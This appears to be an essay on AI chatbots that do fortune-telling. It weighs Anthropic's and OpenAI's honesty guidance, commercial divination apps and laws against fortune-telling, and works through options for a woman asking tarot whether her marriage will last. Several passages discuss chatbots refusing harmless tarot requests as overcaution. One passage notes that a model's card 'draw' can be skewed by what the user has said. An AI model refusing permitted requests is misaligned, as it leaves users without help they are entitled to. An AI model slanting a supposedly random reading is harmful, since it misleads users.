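In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of Claude's intended behavior, dated January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith use tarot to explain what honesty permits. If a user asks what a card means, Claude can explain it without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. They argue that this is not deceptive because the context shows that the answer is about tarot practice, and the user can still ask what Claude thinks of tarot's predictive power. They want Claude to take more care with practices that could cause harm, such as alternative medicine.

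This example covers explaining what a card means, but not predicting what will happen to someone. Any tarot handbook can confirm that the Tower card means sudden upheaval, but "Your husband will leave in the spring" is a claim about a man, even if a card prompted it. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know do not directly express the speaker's own view. The prediction about the husband is performative only if the user knows it doesn't directly express the model's view, so the same words can be honest with one user and misleading with another.

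The constitution also rules out white lies and deliberately vague answers meant to placate people. If a user asks directly whether tarot works, Claude should not dodge the question by saying that many people find it accurate. Companies that build products on Claude may give it another name and personality, but may not have it give users false information that could deceive them. So an app could present Claude as a mystic, but could not have it claim that its predictions are proven when a customer sincerely asks.

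Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance on AI that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. They add that people's trust in AI should depend on how reliable it is. A chatbot that gives tarot readings in the same confident tone as tax advice makes this harder, because its tone doesn't help users distinguish a subject it knows from one that nobody can know.

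OpenAI revised its guidance for models, the Model Spec, in October 2026. It wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation, according to its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Spec's five values include honesty about what the model knows and is uncertain about; helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves; and care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

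Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that applies when a user phrases a decision as a request for a prediction. OpenAI wants a model to consider what users might think if they had more information or time to reflect, for example before they send an angry email. The model may raise such points, but should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". If a user expressed doubts about their marriage, a chatbot that started planning a divorce would break this rule. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Requests for fortune-telling are often difficult, because being honest can conflict with respecting the user's request.

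Both companies are describing goals. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new guidance, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026).

### What the services offer

Other companies sell the reading itself. *Can AI-powered platforms like Tian Qi transform Chinese astrology?* (Yu, 2026) describes a website that the Singapore astrologer Sean Chan built in under two months by giving instructions to an AI. Users enter their time and place of birth and receive charts of their "core identity" and their balance of the five elements. More than 12,000 people registered within two months. Chan says he trained the system on more than 9,000 of his own written consultations. That training may make the readings sound more like his, but it would make them more accurate only if the consultations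 also recorded what later happened to his clients and the system learned from those outcomes.

The Chinese app Cece adds a social network where users can compare birth charts with a partner, discuss readings and meet people whose charts are supposed to be compatible. General chatbots compete with these services at little or no cost. Ling and colleagues report that more than 2 million WeChat posts mentioned "DeepSeek Divination" in February 2025.

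Human practitioners still have a large market. *Gen Z can’t control the future* (Sataua, 2026) cites an estimate that psychic services in the United States earned $2.3 billion in 2025. One new marketplace, Divina, takes 10% of each booking. A business paid per reading earns more when a dissatisfied customer asks again, so it has a financial reason not to discourage repeat readings. A subscription service has a weaker form of this incentive because it needs customers to keep coming back.

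### What the law covers

Existing laws on fortune-telling were mostly written for people or published content. China's *Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem*, in force since March 2020, prohibit online content that promotes "feudal superstition". The 2 million WeChat posts suggest that AI divination is still visible online, although a post that mentions divination doesn't necessarily promote it. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator proposed that providers of humanlike AI services assess users' emotions and dependence, and intervene when they find extreme distress or addiction. That proposal would apply to a companion chatbot whether or not it told fortunes.

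New York's penal law makes it a misdemeanor to claim to tell fortunes for a fee, but exempts shows given "solely for the purpose of entertainment or amusement". This distinction between a game and a sincere claim is roughly right, but a seller can print "for entertainment only" on a page and still write readings that customers take seriously. A rule would be harder to evade if it covered what the service tells someone who sincerely asks whether its predictions are reliable.

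### Readings that a human might refuse

Some users think human fortune-tellers have limits that AI lacks. Participants told Ling and colleagues that an ethical practitioner might refuse questions about life and death or other people's private affairs, and that some older practitioners would not read for anyone under 20. One participant imagined a parent asking whether to let a doctor operate to save a child's life. She thought a human fortune-teller would decline to answer, while an AI might offer comforting but uninformed words.

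This is what clients believe about good practitioners, not a comparison of how humans and machines behave. Some Nuosu diviners volunteered the age at which a client would die. Human advisers are not always gentle, either. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes an Indian mother whose 27-year-old daughter died in a car crash. A well-known guru told her the death was the work of karma and an opportunity to connect with her inner nature. Her family found this cruel and turned to chatbots. Researchers could make a fair comparison by asking practitioners and AI services the same sensitive questions and recording which ones each refused to answer.

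A chatbot can refuse to do a reading and still help. It can help the parent of the sick child without consulting a birth chart, by covering what the parent needs to know: how often the operation succeeds, what will probably happen without it, and what to ask the surgeon.

### "Will my marriage last?"

Suppose a woman ten years into her first marriage asks a chatbot to draw three tarot cards and tell her whether the marriage will last. The chatbot could refuse, do the reading as asked, do the reading and explain what it can and can't tell her, or tell her how often marriages like hers last and then discuss the decision she is making.

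If a model refuses a woman's request for a tarot reading about her marriage, it might reply that it cannot see the future and that she should believe in herself. This reply makes no false claim and gives her no prophecy that could damage the marriage. Developers can also test for refusals easily. But refusing treats her as though she, an adult, could not be trusted with a tarot reading, and it tells her nothing about marriage. Members of one online fortune-telling community joked about getting this kind of answer from ChatGPT. She can easily get a reading elsewhere, perhaps from a service with fewer safeguards. Askell and Carlsmith consider it a fault to refuse reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, and a general refusal to discuss tarot would fit that description.

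If the chatbot performs the reading as asked, it might draw the Tower and announce that her marriage will end in sudden upheaval. The best argument for this policy is that it respects people who know what they are asking for. The marketing researcher Kaidong Yu told Sataua that customers may value feeling heard or having a confusing situation turned into a coherent story. One participant in his research said tarot gave no answer but helped them think through their options. Neither these customers nor a novelist who wants a speech for a fictional fortune-teller needs a warning.

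But the woman may not be playing, and if she believes the prediction, she may help to make it true. Naito and Shirado found that an AI's supposed prediction can change what people do. Unlike a shuffled deck, a language model that "draws" a card without a random number generator can be influenced by what she has said about her husband, because it picks the card much as it picks its other words. She could avoid this by drawing her own cards, as one of Ling and colleagues' participants preferred to do.

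In a sentence or two, the chatbot could explain that the Tower traditionally stands for sudden upheaval but cannot show what her husband will do, and ask whether the image brings anything to mind. She would keep the part of the reading that may help her think, with no reason to take the card as news about him. This goes a little further than the constitution's tarot example requires, but her question is about a real person and she may act on the answer.

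The user may ignore the disclaimer, especially if every reading ends with the same one. She is more likely to notice it next to the claim about her husband than in a standard footer. The rest of the reply also needs to be consistent with it. If the chatbot says it cannot foresee the future but then names the month of the divorce, she may remember that prediction despite the disclaimer.

Another objection is that such a statement can insult a believer. Someone who consults the I Ching as part of a religious practice has not asked for a software company's opinion of it. A chatbot can largely avoid this insult by describing its own limits instead of judging the tradition. It can explain what a text teaches and how practitioners would interpret a sign, and add that it has no way of knowing the future itself. If the user asks whether it thinks the method works, it should answer honestly. It needn't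 repeat its limits to a user who has already made clear that they understand them.

Respecting someone's religion does not always mean performing the reading as asked. GitaGPT, a chatbot based on the Hindu scripture the Bhagavad Gita, offers advice through avatars of the god Krishna. In the ABC News article, which was written by the Associated Press, its founder says he trusts it because it rests on the word of God, and asks, "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" But a program can misinterpret even an authoritative scripture. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion, argues in the same article that interpreting a sacred text requires a community and a context. A believer may therefore object at least as strongly to a chatbot that speaks for a god as to one that admits it can't.

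Finally, the chatbot could set the cards aside. It might tell her that about three quarters of American women's first marriages that last ten years also last twenty, that the figure comes from an older survey, and that it can't predict whether hers will be one of them. Then it could ask why she is wondering. This is the only one of the four policies that gives her information about how long marriages last.

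The number can still mislead her. A narrower group, such as couples of her age and education, would give a different figure, often based on fewer people. She may also hear "three quarters" as a verdict on her own marriage and be falsely reassured or needlessly alarmed. If she only wanted to play with the cards, statistics are a poor substitute. If the chatbot insists that she is really deciding whether to leave, it is claiming to know her mind, which OpenAI's guidance warns against.

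Turning to the decision is useful because she may not need the forecast. Suppose she is considering marriage counseling, which would raise the chance of the marriage lasting from 60% to 70% if things are bad, or from 85% to 95% if they are better than she fears. The gain is 10 percentage points either way. If that is worth it to her, she can book an appointment without knowing which forecast is right. Her choice depends on how much difference counseling would make, and she can learn more about that by talking to her husband than by drawing another card.

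For this question, the chatbot would do best to combine the last two policies. It can interpret the cards she asked for, state plainly that they don't reveal what her husband will do, and offer the base rate or help with a decision if she wants either. At a party, it can just interpret the cards, since everyone knows it's a game. It should give the nursing student completion rates and ask the man thinking of Leeds about work, friends and money. Refusal makes sense in narrower cases, such as when someone wants a reading on whether a named colleague is secretly ill or which medical treatment to choose.

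### Asking again, and signs of distress

If the woman dislikes the Tower and asks for another draw, the chatbot should acknowledge the first card when it presents the new one. It could remind her what the first reading showed and explain that drawing until a good card appears can't tell her anything about her husband. It shouldn't scold her, because she may want another image to think about. If she adds a new fact, such as that he has agreed to counseling, the chatbot should discuss her question afresh.

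A chatbot with memory could also notice when someone asks about the same marriage every night. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has added guidance on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Some users would feel watched if a chatbot brought up last week's question. It could instead ask whether the readings are helping, which is close to Askell and Carlsmith's test of what the person would endorse on reflection. No single chatbot can prevent someone from asking until satisfied, because they could still open a different app.

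Ling and colleagues suggest that after a bad reading, a chatbot should ask how the result relates to the user's worries and what action could change it. This is a good alternative to offering another draw. They also propose a ten-second animation before the answer to make it feel solemn, and a persona modeled on a traditional elder. These would be harmless if everyone understood the reading as a game, but they would make a prediction more persuasive to a sincere believer without making it better informed. They would also undermine a plain statement of what the reading can show.

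They also suggest that a system could look for words such as "scared" or "fail" and switch from a cryptic oracle to a supportive guide. Such words are useful but unreliable hints, since people use them in jokes, and someone in serious trouble may write calmly. The chatbot should also consider what the user has described, how often they have asked, and whether they seem about to act on the answer. One of Ling and colleagues' participants often used AI fortune-telling late at night when she was anxious. This habit is a reason to avoid an ominous prediction and to ask how she is, though it isn't an emergency by itself.

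If the woman says she is afraid of her husband, her safety matters much more than how long the marriage will last. A hopeful card or the 76% figure could encourage her to stay, even though a marriage can last without being good. The chatbot should stop the reading, ask whether she is in danger now, and help her reach someone who can protect her. If she mentions killing herself, it should also stop the reading and help her get immediate support.
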